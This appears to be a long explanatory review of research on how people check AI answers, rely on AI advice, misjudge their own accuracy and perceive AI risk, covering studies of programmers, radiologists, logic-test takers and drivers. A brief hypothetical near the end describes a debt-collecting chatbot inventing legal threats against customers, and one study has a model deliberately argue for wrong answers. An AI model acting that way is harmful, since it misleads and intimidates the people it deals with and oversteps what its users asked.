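People can sometimes check a solution they could never have found. The translator spent a morning failing to find the swapped digits, but once the chatbot had identified the entry, she could compare it with the invoice in a minute. Programmers can test code they couldn't have written by running it. In mathematics, software such as Lean can check every step of a proof written in its formal language, so people who can't follow the proof can still rely on it. They must still make sure that the formal statement of the theorem matches what they meant, which takes some mathematical skill.

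Running code is a limited check, because a program can run without errors and still give the wrong result. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 527 researchers' accounts of using AI for a programming task. In 53% of the accounts, the researchers said they had run the code, while only 3% mentioned automated tests and 2% mentioned review by another person. Scientists often write code to explore data or to simulate something they can't observe, so they don't know beforehand what the right result looks like. Anyone can run such a program, but they may still be unable to tell whether its result is right.

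### Learning from answers nobody marks

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested what people learn about an AI when nobody tells them whether its answers are right. In one experiment, participants answered 30 questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, then discussed five of them with a language model. Each question had two possible answers, and people in a trial run got 47% right, about what they would get by guessing, so most participants had little skill to help them check the model's answers.

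The researchers had instructed the model to argue for a particular answer on each question. On the first four questions, some participants had a helpful model, which always argued for the right answer, and others had an unhelpful one, which always argued for a wrong answer. On the fifth, both models argued against a correct answer that the participant had given and felt sure about.

Among participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation, 67% of those with the helpful model gave up their right answer on the fifth question, compared with 21% of those with the unhelpful one. Among participants who never learned the correct answers, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Without feedback, a model's four wrong answers in a row didn't noticeably reduce its influence.

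These people could resist some false arguments. When they disagreed with the model during the first four conversations, it persuaded 81% of them if it argued for the truth and 48% if it didn't. But its bad arguments didn't make them trust it less later. Confidence in a right answer also gave some protection. Across the study's four experiments, language models persuaded an estimated 82% of people who were 50% confident in the right answer and 60% of those who were 90% confident. Confidence in a wrong answer made less difference (83% and 77%). An ordinary chatbot isn't instructed to persuade people of a chosen answer, so the exact percentages may not apply to everyday use.

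### Programmers reading AI code

Programmers have the skill to check AI-written code, yet they miss many mistakes. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, asked 86 Python programmers to judge assertions, which are lines of code that state what must be true of a program's result and raise an error if it isn't. The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately, but only 49% of the incorrect ones. They were about equally confident in both judgments, at roughly 4 on a scale from 0 to 5.

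One incorrect assertion was for a function that lists the items two lists have in common, each once. If the first list contains the number 1 twice, the assertion requires it to appear twice in the result, so it fails on the correct answer. It would be much easier to find this error by trying the assertion on two short lists than by reading it. Plain-English explanations gave no overall benefit, and poor ones made programmers more confident than no explanation did. The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes, but the remaining ones may be just as hard to see.

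Experience seems to make programmers somewhat more careful. In a survey of 116 people, *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) found that those with more years of experience read AI-written code more closely (a modest correlation of 0.27). Only a quarter of all respondents said they read every line thoroughly before running it. O'Brien and colleagues, however, found that researchers' ways of checking varied little with programming experience. Both results could be true if novices and experts both say they read the code, but experts read it better. *Novice Developers Produce Larger Review Overhead for Project Maintainers while Vibe Coding* (2026) found that AI-assisted contributions from novices make more work for reviewers. This may be because novices miss more mistakes, but they may also ask the AI for the wrong thing.

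More careful users don't necessarily have a lower opinion of the AI. In *From Prompting to Verification* (2026), programmers at all levels of experience rated AI-written code similarly. They found it useful for quick prototypes, but fragile and sometimes wrong in ways that are hard to notice. O'Brien and colleagues did find that less experienced programmers had more confidence in the tool than in themselves, while experienced ones had more confidence in themselves. But this difference could come entirely from how the programmers rated themselves.

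### Experts who reject good advice

Some well-known evidence that experts make poor use of AI comes from studies of older systems. Logg and colleagues compared 70 people who worked in US national security with 301 online workers. Everyone estimated a person's weight from a photograph and the chances of three events, such as Britain formally starting to leave the European Union before July 2017. They then saw a second estimate, described as coming from an algorithm or from other people, and could revise their own.

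The online workers moved further towards the advice when they thought an algorithm had produced it, while the professionals moved only a little towards either human or algorithmic advice. The two groups forecast about equally well with human advice, but the professionals did worse with algorithmic advice because they ignored more of it. The advice was mostly good, although it gave only a 12% chance to one event that did happen. The result is weak evidence of what experts think of machines, since the professionals ignored human advice too. They seem to have trusted their own judgment too much.

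Radiologists in a later experiment did adjust their judgements towards an AI's estimates, but on average they became no more accurate. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026; first circulated in 2023) tested 227 radiologists, who read chest X-rays with and without an AI's estimates of the chance of disease. The AI, an image classifier described in 2019, was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, judged against the combined opinion of five specialists. Seeing its estimates made the radiologists more accurate when the estimated chance of a disease was close to zero, and less accurate when it was intermediate.

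The researchers found two errors behind this. Radiologists gave the AI's reading too little weight compared with their own, and they treated the two readings as separate evidence although both came largely from the same X-ray. Suppose a radiologist and the AI each start with a 50% estimate of the chance of disease and raise it to 80% after seeing a shadow on the image. If they had seen separate evidence, the radiologist could multiply their odds of 4 to 1 to get 16 to 1, or about 94%. But they saw the same shadow, so the combined estimate should stay close to 80%.

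Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) analysed 140 of these radiologists and found that neither experience, specialisation nor familiarity with AI tools reliably predicted who would benefit from the AI.

Language models have also helped doctors less than hoped. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. The median score was 76% for those who could use a language model and 74% for those who couldn't. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

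In some newer studies, doctors with less training gain the most from AI support. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* found that it raised the share of correct stroke treatment decisions from 67% to 83% among junior specialists and from 60% to 85% among non-specialists. Expert specialists had less room to improve, and their gain was too small to distinguish from chance. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, 28 doctors at four levels of experience diagnosed rare blood diseases, and the differences between the levels disappeared once the doctors saw a model's suggestions.

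But people can gain more from an AI without judging it better. A novice who accepts all of its advice will improve a lot if the AI is good. Good judgment requires appropriate reliance, which means following AI advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarises earlier research on radiologists, which found that experienced radiologists more often ignored correct advice, while novices were more easily misled by wrong advice.

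In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, doctors diagnosed ear diseases from images, then saw an AI's diagnosis and could change their own. The paper reports how often they overruled the AI and how often they were right not to follow it.

| | Accepted the AI's diagnosis when it differed from theirs | Final diagnosis right after rejecting it |
|---|---|---|
| Professors | 66% (50 of 76) | 42% (11 of 26) |
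| Senior residents | 84% (157 of 187) | 47% (14 of 30) |
| Junior residents | 80% (188 of 236) | 17% (8 of 48) |

The least experienced doctors were much worse at choosing when to overrule the AI. But the professors were no better at this than the senior residents. They rejected the AI's advice about twice as often, and even they were usually wrong when they did. Doctors who accepted the AI's diagnosis were right 96% of the time, so disagreeing with it on these images was usually a mistake.

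Across medicine as a whole, the pattern is less clear. Jackson, Brown and colleagues reviewed 45 studies in *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (2025). AI improved the performance of experts and non-experts by similar amounts in nine studies, helped non-experts more in six, and helped experts more in two. Four of the five studies that measured attitudes found that experts trusted AI less or thought it less helpful than non-experts did. The clearest sign in the review that skill helps people judge AI comes from only two studies, which found that experts were less likely to follow incorrect advice.

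### Poor in my field, good in yours

A popular claim is that people find AI unimpressive in their own field and brilliant in everyone else's. People often call this Gell-Mann amnesia. According to Nielsen's *The “A” in “AI” Stands For Amnesia*, the writer Michael Crichton coined the term after a conversation with the physicist Murray Gell-Mann. It originally described people who see how bad the news is on a subject they know but still trust it on other subjects. Rupert (2026) calls the AI version "a pretty well documented phenomenon". Many people report it, but no one seems to have tested it directly.

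The impression could have several causes. Experts may see more errors, as we would expect from the checking limit. They may be defending their status, since an AI that does their job well makes their skill less special. Or the AI may really be worse in some fields, and people from those fields may complain the most.

Imagine accountants and translators both rating the same chatbot answers out of ten. With invented numbers, the explanations would predict:

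| | Accountants rate bookkeeping | Accountants rate translation | Translators rate bookkeeping | Translators rate translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts see more errors, or defend their status | 5 | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| AI is worse at bookkeeping | 5 | 8 | 5 | 8 |

A survey of accountants alone would give the same two numbers in both rows. To test whether accountants are noticing more errors or defending their status, researchers could tell half of the raters that a human colleague wrote the answers. Accountants who notice more errors should do so whoever they think wrote the answers, while those defending their status should be harsher when they think an AI did, mainly when the subject is bookkeeping.

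The evidence is mixed. Doctors' lower trust in AI fits the claim, but programmers' ratings of AI-written code don't, because they were much the same at every level of experience. The national security professionals discounted human advice as well, so they probably weren't defending themselves against machines in particular.

The amnesia half of the claim, that people fail to apply what they learned in one field to others, is doubtful too. In the trivia experiment, people who saw an AI's poor scores on two topics lowered their expectations for all four, which is the opposite mistake. The participants in Jones's study who got no feedback behaved more like Crichton's newspaper readers, since they resisted many of the model's false arguments and then trusted it as much as before. Perhaps people generalize from a clear failure but not from a vague suspicion. Generalizing isn't always right, because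 an AI's abilities can be very uneven.

### Different models for different work

People may also disagree about AI because they use different AI. Andrej Karpathy, who used to work on AI at OpenAI and Tesla, made this argument in an April 2026 post on X. Axios' *The three realities of AI* quotes his opening remark that there is "a growing gap in understanding of AI capability". He argued that many people had tried a free version of ChatGPT the year before and still judged AI by it. Others paid for the strongest models and used them professionally for programming, mathematics or research, where he thought recent gains were by far the largest.

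Karpathy gave two reasons for those gains. Developers can train a model automatically on tasks where a computer can check the answer, for example by running tests on code. Companies also earn more from these tasks, so they work harder on improving them. Good writing and advice are harder to check, and he thought AI had improved less at them. An AI could therefore spend an hour successfully reorganising a large program while a free voice assistant failed a silly question about whether to walk or drive to a car wash.

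If this is right, the checking limit is connected to what AI is good at. The tests that let programmers verify an answer also let developers train a model to produce it. Programmers then get better answers than other people, and better evidence that the answers are good. That fits poorly with the amnesia claim, because the people most impressed by AI would be experts using it in their own field. However, Karpathy was describing reactions he had seen online and didn't measure anyone's skill or opinions.

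In July 2026 YouGov asked 1,110 American adults whether AI or humans are better at answering different kinds of question, and the results give some support to the link between use and opinion.

| Questions that require | AI is better | AI is worse |
|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 44% | 18% |
| Complex reasoning | 33% | 28% |
| Creativity | 25% | 37% |

For all three, people who said they use AI a lot were more likely than those who rarely or never use it to say that AI is better. Karpathy's argument suggests that the gap between heavy and light users should be wider for complex reasoning than for creativity, but YouGov's article doesn't give the size of the gaps. Respondents who said AI is better at thinking than they are outnumbered those who said it is worse, so people don't generally seem to be protecting their pride.

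Heavy users may rate AI highly because they have seen more of what it can do, or people who already rate it highly may choose to use it more. Suppose that using AI changes no one's mind, and that 40 people out of 100 think AI is better than humans. Half of those 40 become heavy users, compared with a tenth of the other 60. Then 20 of the 26 heavy users (77%) would still think AI is better, compared with 20 of the remaining 74 people (27%).

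Anthropic found in a March 2026 report, cited by Axios, that experienced AI users try harder tasks and succeed more often, so two people with the same subscription may see quite different performance. Skill at the task itself could have the opposite effect. If less skilled people gain more from AI, they have more reason to use and admire it. Politics may matter as well, since YouGov notes that Republicans are more likely than Democrats to use AI and to expect good effects from it.

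An experiment could separate some of these causes. Researchers would measure how good light users are at their own work, then give a randomly chosen half of them a paid AI subscription for a few months. The researchers would also have to assign the tasks, because otherwise the programmers would use the AI for code and the translators for translation, and a difference in their opinions could still come from the people, the work or the AI.

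## How does self-confidence affect reliance on AI?

People who are sure of themselves ask AI for help less often and hand fewer decisions over to it. This can lead to worse choices even when they know exactly how reliable the AI is, because choosing between their own answer and the AI's means comparing how likely each is to be right, and they may misjudge their own accuracy.

Suppose the translator is sorting the business's receipts into tax categories. She gets 60% of them right but believes she gets 80% right. The chatbot gets 75% right, and she knows this. Because she thinks she is more accurate, she ignores the chatbot, and her accuracy is 15 percentage points lower than if she had relied on it. The first row of the table shows this case, and the other rows change only her actual and believed accuracy.

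| How often she is right | How often she thinks she is right | Whose answers she uses | What she loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | Her own | 15 points |
| 40% | 60% | The chatbot's | Nothing |
| 85% | 70% | The chatbot's | 10 points |

She overrates herself by 20 points in each of the first two rows, but this leads her to a worse choice only in the first. In the last row she underrates herself and relies on the chatbot too much.

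She could beat the chatbot's 75% by deciding for each receipt whether to sort it herself. Suppose half the receipts are simple and she gets 90% of those right, but only 30% of the difficult ones, while the chatbot gets 75% of each. If she sorts the simple ones and leaves the difficult ones to the chatbot, 82.5% will be right. To do this, she needs to know which receipts she is likely to get wrong, not her average accuracy, and a person can be good at judging one of these and bad at judging the other.

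### Which kind of confidence matters more?

In *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1994), John Lee and Neville Moray studied people running a simulated pasteurisation plant, which they could control by hand or leave to automatic controllers. The operators generally used the automatic controllers when they trusted them more than they trusted themselves, and took over when they trusted themselves more.

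*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025) tested whether the same is true of chatbots. In the first experiment, 200 Americans planned four events, including a camping trip and a staff retreat. Before planning each one, they rated their confidence in their own planning and in the AI's. They could then ask for a plan that GPT-4 had written in advance, and did so 81% of the time.

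Confidence in the AI and self-confidence mattered about equally in whether people asked for the AI's plan. The odds of asking were about five times as high when confidence in the AI was one standard deviation higher, and about one-fifth as high when self-confidence was one standard deviation higher. Confidence made much less difference to how closely people followed the plan once they had it. Over half of the plans people submitted after asking were more than 80% similar to the AI's text.

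Copying had benefits and drawbacks. In a second experiment, the researchers deleted three important steps from the AI's plan for two of the events, then randomly chose which of 300 people would get it. People who got the plan covered 56% of the steps in a model answer, compared with 44% for those who worked alone. But they included only 18% of the deleted steps, compared with 25% for the others. Self-confident people included more of the deleted steps, but getting the plan reduced that number about as much for them as for everyone else.

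An earlier chess study by Chong and others (2022) found that people's use of an AI's suggestions depended mainly on their self-confidence. Colombatto and colleagues suggest this was because the AI proposed single moves without giving reasons, so people had little basis for an opinion of it. A plan for a camping trip gives people more to judge.

### Choosing case by case

In Spitzer and Holstein's *Believing vs. Achieving* (2026), people had even less information. Each of 240 participants saw 12 cases describing an American's age, education, occupation and working hours. For each case, they either judged for themselves whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year or handed the case to an AI that was right 77% of the time. They also rated how well suited they and the AI were to each case. They never saw the AI's answers or found out whether their choices had turned out well.

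Before starting, participants also rated their own ability and the AI's in general. Average ratings were 72% to 80% for themselves and 65% to 72% for the AI, depending on the group. They kept most of the cases rather than handing them to the AI, as we would expect from people who thought they were better judges than the AI. The study's estimates imply that a typical participant with no extra information handed over about one case in seven.

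These general beliefs carried over to the individual cases. In the group with no extra information, people who had rated themselves 10 points higher in general rated themselves about 5.5 points higher on the cases, and people who had rated the AI 10 points higher in general rated it 4.7 points higher on the cases. Spitzer and Holstein call the general beliefs anchors, meaning first judgments that later ones stay too close to. But someone who thinks she is good at guessing incomes should expect to do well on a typical case, so this pattern alone doesn't show that people adjusted too little.

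In three of the four groups, people also rated the AI 7 to 10 points higher on particular cases than they had in general. Spitzer and Holstein call this "AI optimism", although the ratings for particular cases averaged 68% to 75%, slightly below the AI's actual accuracy. The two ratings hardly differed in the fourth group, which could look up only how accurate the AI was for different kinds of people.

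The next table shows how strongly people's choice to hand a case to the AI depended on whether they rated themselves, or the AI, higher on that case than in general. The numbers are changes in the log-odds of handing the case over, so a negative number means people were more likely to keep it.

| What people could look up | Rating themselves higher | Rating the AI higher |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −3.1 | +1.1 |
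| How income varies with age, education and so on | −4.6 | +2.0 |
| Where the AI was more and less accurate | −4.2 | +3.3 |
| Both | −3.7 | +2.3 |

Self-confidence affected reliance more than confidence in the AI did in every group, as it did in chess. The two effects were closest in size when people knew where the AI was accurate, which fits the explanation by Colombatto and colleagues. The ratings may exaggerate both effects, though, because someone who has already decided to handle a case herself has a reason to rate herself highly on it.

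These choices did little to improve the results. When people rated themselves higher than usual on a case, the final answer was somewhat less likely to be right, and rating the AI higher made no reliable difference. Suppose a person would get 67 cases out of 100 right and the AI 77. She would gain about one right answer by handing over ten cases at random, but nearly eight by handing over ten she would have got wrong, provided that the AI does as well on those as on the others. So delegating more doesn't help much unless people can tell which cases they will get wrong, and their ratings seem to have been a poor guide to that.

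The AI in this study was a simple decision tree, and people had no chance to learn from their results. They might choose better if they were told after each case who had been right.

### People who overrate themselves

If confident people rely less on AI, people who are confident without good reason should rely on it too little. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) tested this with 249 people solving logical reasoning problems. Each problem had a short passage, a question and four possible answers. Participants chose an answer, saw the AI's answer, and could then change their own. After six problems, four of which the AI answered correctly, they estimated how many of their final answers were correct. The researchers then divided them into three groups by comparing each person's estimate with the actual number.

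| | Underestimated their score | Judged it accurately | Overestimated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers right | 72% | 61% | 45% |
| Switched to the AI's answer when they disagreed with it | 50% | 53% | 32% |
| Corrected a wrong answer when the AI was right | 65% | 58% | 27% |
| Kept a right answer when the AI was wrong | 67% | 41% | 27% |

People who overestimated their scores would have done much better, scoring 67%, if they had accepted all of the AI's advice. He et al. conclude that these people ignored good advice because they had an inflated view of their own performance. This explanation would also fit the national security professionals who made worse forecasts because they ignored an algorithm.

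But causation could also run the other way, because people estimated their scores after taking or rejecting the advice. Suppose two people each expect to get four out of six. One accepts good advice and gets five, while the other rejects it and gets three. The study counts the first as underestimating herself and the second as overestimating himself, although they were equally confident.

The last row of the table makes it more likely that the groups partly separate people who did well from people who did badly. Overconfident people should keep their answers whether those are right or wrong, yet the people who overestimated their scores were the worst at keeping right answers. A clearer test would ask people how confident they are before they see any advice.

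### The Dunning-Kruger effect

He and colleagues interpret their result as an example of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who are bad at something overestimate how good they are at it. In 1999 Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported that people who scored in the lowest quarter on tests of humour, grammar and logic greatly overestimated their performance. They argued that doing a task well takes the same skill as noticing that you have done it badly, so someone who knows little grammar writes faulty sentences and can't see what is wrong with them. In the logic experiment, 46 of the 63 lowest scorers overestimated themselves, compared with 7 of the 63 highest scorers.

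Gignac and Zajenkowski argued in 2020 that part of this pattern may be a statistical artefact. Suppose everyone who takes a 20-question test guesses that they got 13 right, whatever their score. If the lowest quarter averaged 5 and the highest quarter averaged 15, the lowest quarter overestimated their scores by 8 on average and the highest quarter underestimated theirs by 2. A chart of these results would look like the Dunning-Kruger effect, even though strong and weak scorers alike know nothing about how well they did.

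Luck adds to the pattern. Some people in the lowest quarter had a bad day, so if they guess their score from how they usually do, they will guess too high. The opposite happens in the top quarter. On a second test, both groups would tend to score closer to the average, which statisticians call regression to the mean.

Several large studies have replicated the pattern, including one of more than 3,500 people by Jansen and others (2021). Replication alone doesn't answer the objection, since an artefact would appear in large studies too. Researchers need to work out how much of the pattern would result from luck and general overconfidence, and whether these explain all of it.

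### A tutorial that seemed to backfire

Regression to the mean also makes it hard to interpret the other half of the logic experiment. About half of the participants worked through a four-problem tutorial between the first six problems and a second set of six. After each tutorial problem, they saw the right answer and, if their own was wrong, an explanation of why. The AI gave wrong advice on two of the four problems. The tutorial was meant to show people their own limits and lead them to use the AI better.

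Among the 87 people who had misjudged their first score and then took the tutorial, the average error in their estimates fell from 1.67 problems to 1.14. But they didn't all use the AI better:

| | Underestimated at first: before | After | Overestimated at first: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers right | 73% | 55% | 46% | 51% |
| Corrected a wrong answer when the AI was right | 68% | 45% | 24% | 36% |
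| Kept a right answer when the AI was wrong | 72% | 30% | 29% | 52% |

People who had overestimated themselves improved a little, but not enough to meet the study's standard for a reliable result, while those who had underestimated themselves got much worse. He and colleagues suggest that the tutorial may have made the underestimators think they were better than the AI, or discouraged them from relying on it by showing them its mistakes.

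Both explanations are plausible, but chance could have produced much of the pattern. The researchers formed the groups from the results of the first six problems, so people who had been lucky were more likely to be grouped with those who underestimated themselves. Even without a tutorial, their scores would probably have fallen and those of the unlucky would have risen. Both groups' scores did move towards the overall average of 57%. Chance may also explain the improvement in self-assessment, since all 87 people were chosen because they had guessed wrong the first time.

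Comparing each group with similar people who hadn't taken the tutorial would help settle this, but He and colleagues compared each group only with its own earlier results. Across all participants, they found no reliable difference in scores or reliance between those who took the tutorial and those who didn't. The tutorial may have helped one group and harmed the other, but it's just as possible that it did very little. The safer lesson for anyone designing training in self-assessment is that a better estimate of one's own score doesn't guarantee better use of an AI.

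### Overestimating a score earned with AI

People also have to judge the work they do with AI. *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which people worked on 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. They had to consult ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, at least once on each problem. In the first experiment, 246 people got 13.0 right on average but thought they had got 16.5.

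In the second experiment, 207 of the 452 participants worked without AI. All participants knew they would earn a bonus for accurately estimating their own score.

| | Without AI | With ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 9.7 | 13.3 |
| Problems they thought they had solved | 13.6 | 17.1 |
| Overestimate | 3.9 | 3.8 |

ChatGPT raised people's scores by 3.6 and their estimates of those scores by 3.5. People were just as overconfident without AI, although *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, a press release from the Finnish research institute HIIT, attributes the overconfidence to AI. The bonus doesn't seem to have eliminated their overconfidence.

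Both groups were also poor at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer from the same participant, the chance that the participant was more confident in the right one was about 62% with AI and 61% without it. Guessing would give 50%. So people who use their confidence to decide which of ChatGPT's answers to check will often check right answers and miss wrong ones.

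### Why the Dunning-Kruger effect vanished

Fernandes and colleagues report that the Dunning-Kruger effect disappeared when people used ChatGPT. They base this on a statistical model that separates general overconfidence from a lack of knowledge about one's own level. The lowest scorers still overestimated themselves the most, by 4.5 problems in the first experiment, compared with 1.7 for the highest scorers.

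In the model, a person with skill *θ* (theta) gets a share Φ(*θ*) of the problems right. Φ is a standard S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and reaches 50% when *θ* is 0. The share she thinks she got right is

Φ((*θ* + *b*)/*σ*).

The bias, *b*, is how much people overrate themselves in general. The noise, *σ* (sigma), reflects how little they know about their own level, and values above 1 pull everyone's guess towards the middle. The researchers count the result as a Dunning-Kruger effect only if *b* is above 0 and *σ* is above 1. For example, with *b* at 0.4:

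| | Share right | Share they think is right, *σ* = 1 | Share they think is right, *σ* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak solver (*θ* = −1) | 16% | 27% | 34% |
| Strong solver (*θ* = 1) | 84% | 92% | 82% |

When *σ* is 1, both solvers are somewhat overconfident. When it is 1.5, the weak solver is very overconfident and the strong one slightly underrates herself. In the second experiment, the estimate of *σ* was 1.53 without AI and 1.13 with it, and the second figure was not distinguishable from 1. The difference was larger in the first experiment, where the estimate was 1.01 for people using ChatGPT, compared with 1.78 for the people in the 2021 study, who had solved the same problems without AI.

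This may be because ChatGPT evened out people's scores, rather than because it helped weak solvers see their limits. In the first experiment, 59% of participants described relying heavily on ChatGPT, for instance by pasting in each problem and accepting the answer. Two people who do this will get similar scores, however much they differ in skill. When scores reflect fewer differences in skill, the Dunning-Kruger effect is less likely to appear. Fernandes and colleagues mention that AI may have made people equally skilled but no more aware of how well they were doing.

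### Knowing about AI and judging oneself

Participants who said they understood the technical side of AI overestimated their scores more. The correlation was about 0.2 in both experiments, so self-reported technical knowledge accounted for roughly 4% of the variance in overestimation. People who said they could use AI well or evaluate it critically were also more confident in their answers, but the links between these self-ratings and overestimation were weaker and mostly too small to distinguish from chance.

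The study measured AI knowledge by asking people to rate their own, so it can't show that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence", which is what Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, says in the press release. Someone who tends to overrate herself will probably claim both to know a lot about AI and to have solved a lot of problems. A test of AI knowledge could give a different result, as it did in the Rutgers survey. Still, the study suggests that self-reported AI knowledge is a poor sign that someone can judge her own work with AI.

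### Taking credit for the AI's answers

People may mistake the AI's competence for their own. This would be the reverse of projection, since they would be using the machine to judge themselves. Colombatto and colleagues cite studies of a similar effect, in which people who had searched the web became more confident in their own knowledge, as if they had already known what they found.

But the law school problems don't provide much evidence for this. In the first experiment, Fernandes and colleagues asked people how many problems they could solve without AI. The average answer was 11.6 both before and after the test. That is probably too high, since people in the 2021 study averaged 9.5, but using ChatGPT hadn't raised it. People overrated ChatGPT, thinking it would get about 18 problems right on its own when it averaged 13.7. Someone who accepts most of ChatGPT's answers and believes that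 nearly all of them are right will overestimate her score even if she takes no credit for the answers.

The event-planning experiment is a better test, because people were randomly assigned to receive advice or not, and they rated their confidence in themselves separately from their confidence in the AI. Colombatto and colleagues conclude that advice increased both. The evidence is clear for confidence in the AI, which was higher after planning among people who had received its advice.

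The effect of advice on self-confidence is less clear, because the average rating after planning was the same with advice as without it. However, people who began unsure of themselves ended up a little more confident with advice than without it, while those who began confident ended up a little less so. People who copied more of the plan also felt more confident in themselves afterwards, but they chose how much to copy, so copying may not have caused the difference.

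By the last event, which everyone planned alone, people who had received advice on the previous two were no more confident in themselves than people who had never received any. Two plans may be too few to change someone's opinion of their own ability, and the result could be different for someone who has let a chatbot write their plans for a year.

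## Do beliefs about AI's workings and abilities change how risky it seems?

People's beliefs about AI are linked to how risky they find it, but most of the links are weak, and it is hard to show that changing a belief changes how risky AI seems to them. When researchers persuaded people that they were worse drivers than they had thought, those people still demanded about as much safety from self-driving cars as everyone else did.

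Perceived ability can also affect perceived risk in either direction, because AI can do harm in two ways. It can fail at something useful, as when a chatbot enters a tax payment in the wrong year, or it can succeed at something harmful, as when it helps a fraudster write convincing invoices. Someone who comes to see AI as more capable should worry less about the first kind of harm and more about the second. If a survey asks only how risky AI is, these changes could cancel out in the answers.

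### How a wrong idea of AI could hide a risk

Suppose the translator and the accountant let their chatbot email customers who owe them money, and tell it to get as many invoices paid as it can. One risk is that it will invent legal threats, which neither of them asked for.

If the translator believes that a chatbot looks up its replies or follows a script, as about two thirds of Americans did in the Searchlight survey, she may find this hard to imagine, because somebody would have had to write the threats. She might worry more that the database will leak her customers' addresses.

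If she thinks the chatbot has a human-like mind, she will look for human motives. It has always been polite and doesn't need the money, so she sees no reason for it to bully anyone. But a system trained to get results could threaten customers without wishing them harm. The same belief could make her worry too much if she imagines the chatbot resents the work.

A silly mistake could also reassure her. If the chatbot miscounted a list of invoices last week, she may decide that it isn't clever enough to be dangerous. As with the strong and weak solvers earlier, failing at an easy task makes success at a hard one, such as breaking into a customer's bank account, seem less likely. But a silly mistake is a good reason to worry more about harm that comes from failure.

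The maths experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux supports part of this last route, but they didn't ask about danger. The ideas about scripts and human motives are best treated as hypotheses. Researchers could test the idea about scripts by teaching a random half of participants how a language model produces text, then asking everyone how likely such a model is to do something nobody planned.

### Drivers who think they are better than average

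In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) studied the link between how well people think they do a task and how safe they want a machine to be at it. If a woman believes she has a third as many accidents as the average driver, a self-driving car that has half as many as average will seem less safe to her than driving herself. Her reasoning is sound, but far more people believe they are that safe than can be right.

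In the first of two American surveys, 1,745 people estimated what share of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. The median answer was 66%. They also gave the lowest level of safety at which they would accept a ride, half of them in a self-driving car and half with a human Uber or Lyft driver. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver. The RAND Corporation had estimated that introducing self-driving cars at that level of safety, instead of waiting until they were nearly perfect, would save hundreds of thousands of lives over thirty years.

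Most people can be safer than average if a few very bad drivers cause most of the accidents. The second survey therefore asked 896 people what percentage of American drivers they were safer than. If people judged themselves accurately, the median answer would be about 50%, but it was 76%.

In both surveys, people who rated their own driving more highly also demanded more safety. The table, calculated from estimates by Shariff and colleagues, shows odds ratios for accepting a ride at a given safety level. Each ratio divides the odds for people who thought they drove more safely than that level by the odds for people who didn't. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. A ratio of 0.23 means that if half of the less confident people would accept the ride, about 19% of the more confident ones would.

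| Safety level | First survey: self-driving car | First survey: human driver | Second survey: self-driving car | Second survey: human driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.14 |
| 75 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| 90 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.14 |

(The levels are percentages of accidents avoided in the first survey and percentages of drivers outperformed in the second.)

The link was strong for human drivers in both surveys, but for self-driving cars it was much weaker in the second. Some of the link may not come from self-confidence. People gave both answers on a slider from 0 to 100, so anyone who tends to choose high numbers would look both confident and demanding. Cautious people may also drive carefully and want a careful car, without one causing the other.

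The researchers therefore ran an experiment with 1,925 online workers in 2018. Half of them first read that most people overrate themselves, with driving as one of the examples. On average, this group rated themselves safer than 61% of drivers, compared with 73% for the others. They also demanded less safety from a human driver, but their demands on self-driving cars didn't reliably change. Across the whole experiment, people on average wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers and a human driver to be safer than 68%.

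People's opinion of their own driving seems to affect the standard they set for other drivers, but has little effect on the standard they set for a machine. The experiment could have missed a small effect, and people who learned about the bias still rated themselves above average. Even so, making people humbler about their driving probably wouldn't make self-driving cars much more acceptable to them. Shariff and colleagues attribute the higher standard for machines to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use an algorithm even when it does as well as a person. They cite research suggesting that people trust an algorithm less when they have less control over it.

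These studies measured how much risk people would accept, not how much they perceived, because the question specified how safe the car was. The results aren't evidence of self-projection either, because a driver can judge a car against her own record without assuming that it drives the way she does.

### Knowing more and fearing less

People who know more about AI tend to fear it slightly less, but they aren't always keener to use it. In seven studies, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) mostly found that people who knew less about AI wanted to use it more (*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*). Most people they asked had expected the opposite, and all 36 executives they asked at a large European insurance company said they would aim AI products at customers who knew more about AI.

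In the most informative study on risk, 1,000 people answered 17 questions about AI, getting 12.6 right on average, and rated several statements on seven-point scales. The next table uses the study's estimates to compare a typical person who got 15 questions right with one who got 10.

| What people rated | Person with 15 right, compared with 10 |
|---|---|
| How capable AI is | 0.35 higher |
| Fear of AI's effect on humanity | 0.45 lower |
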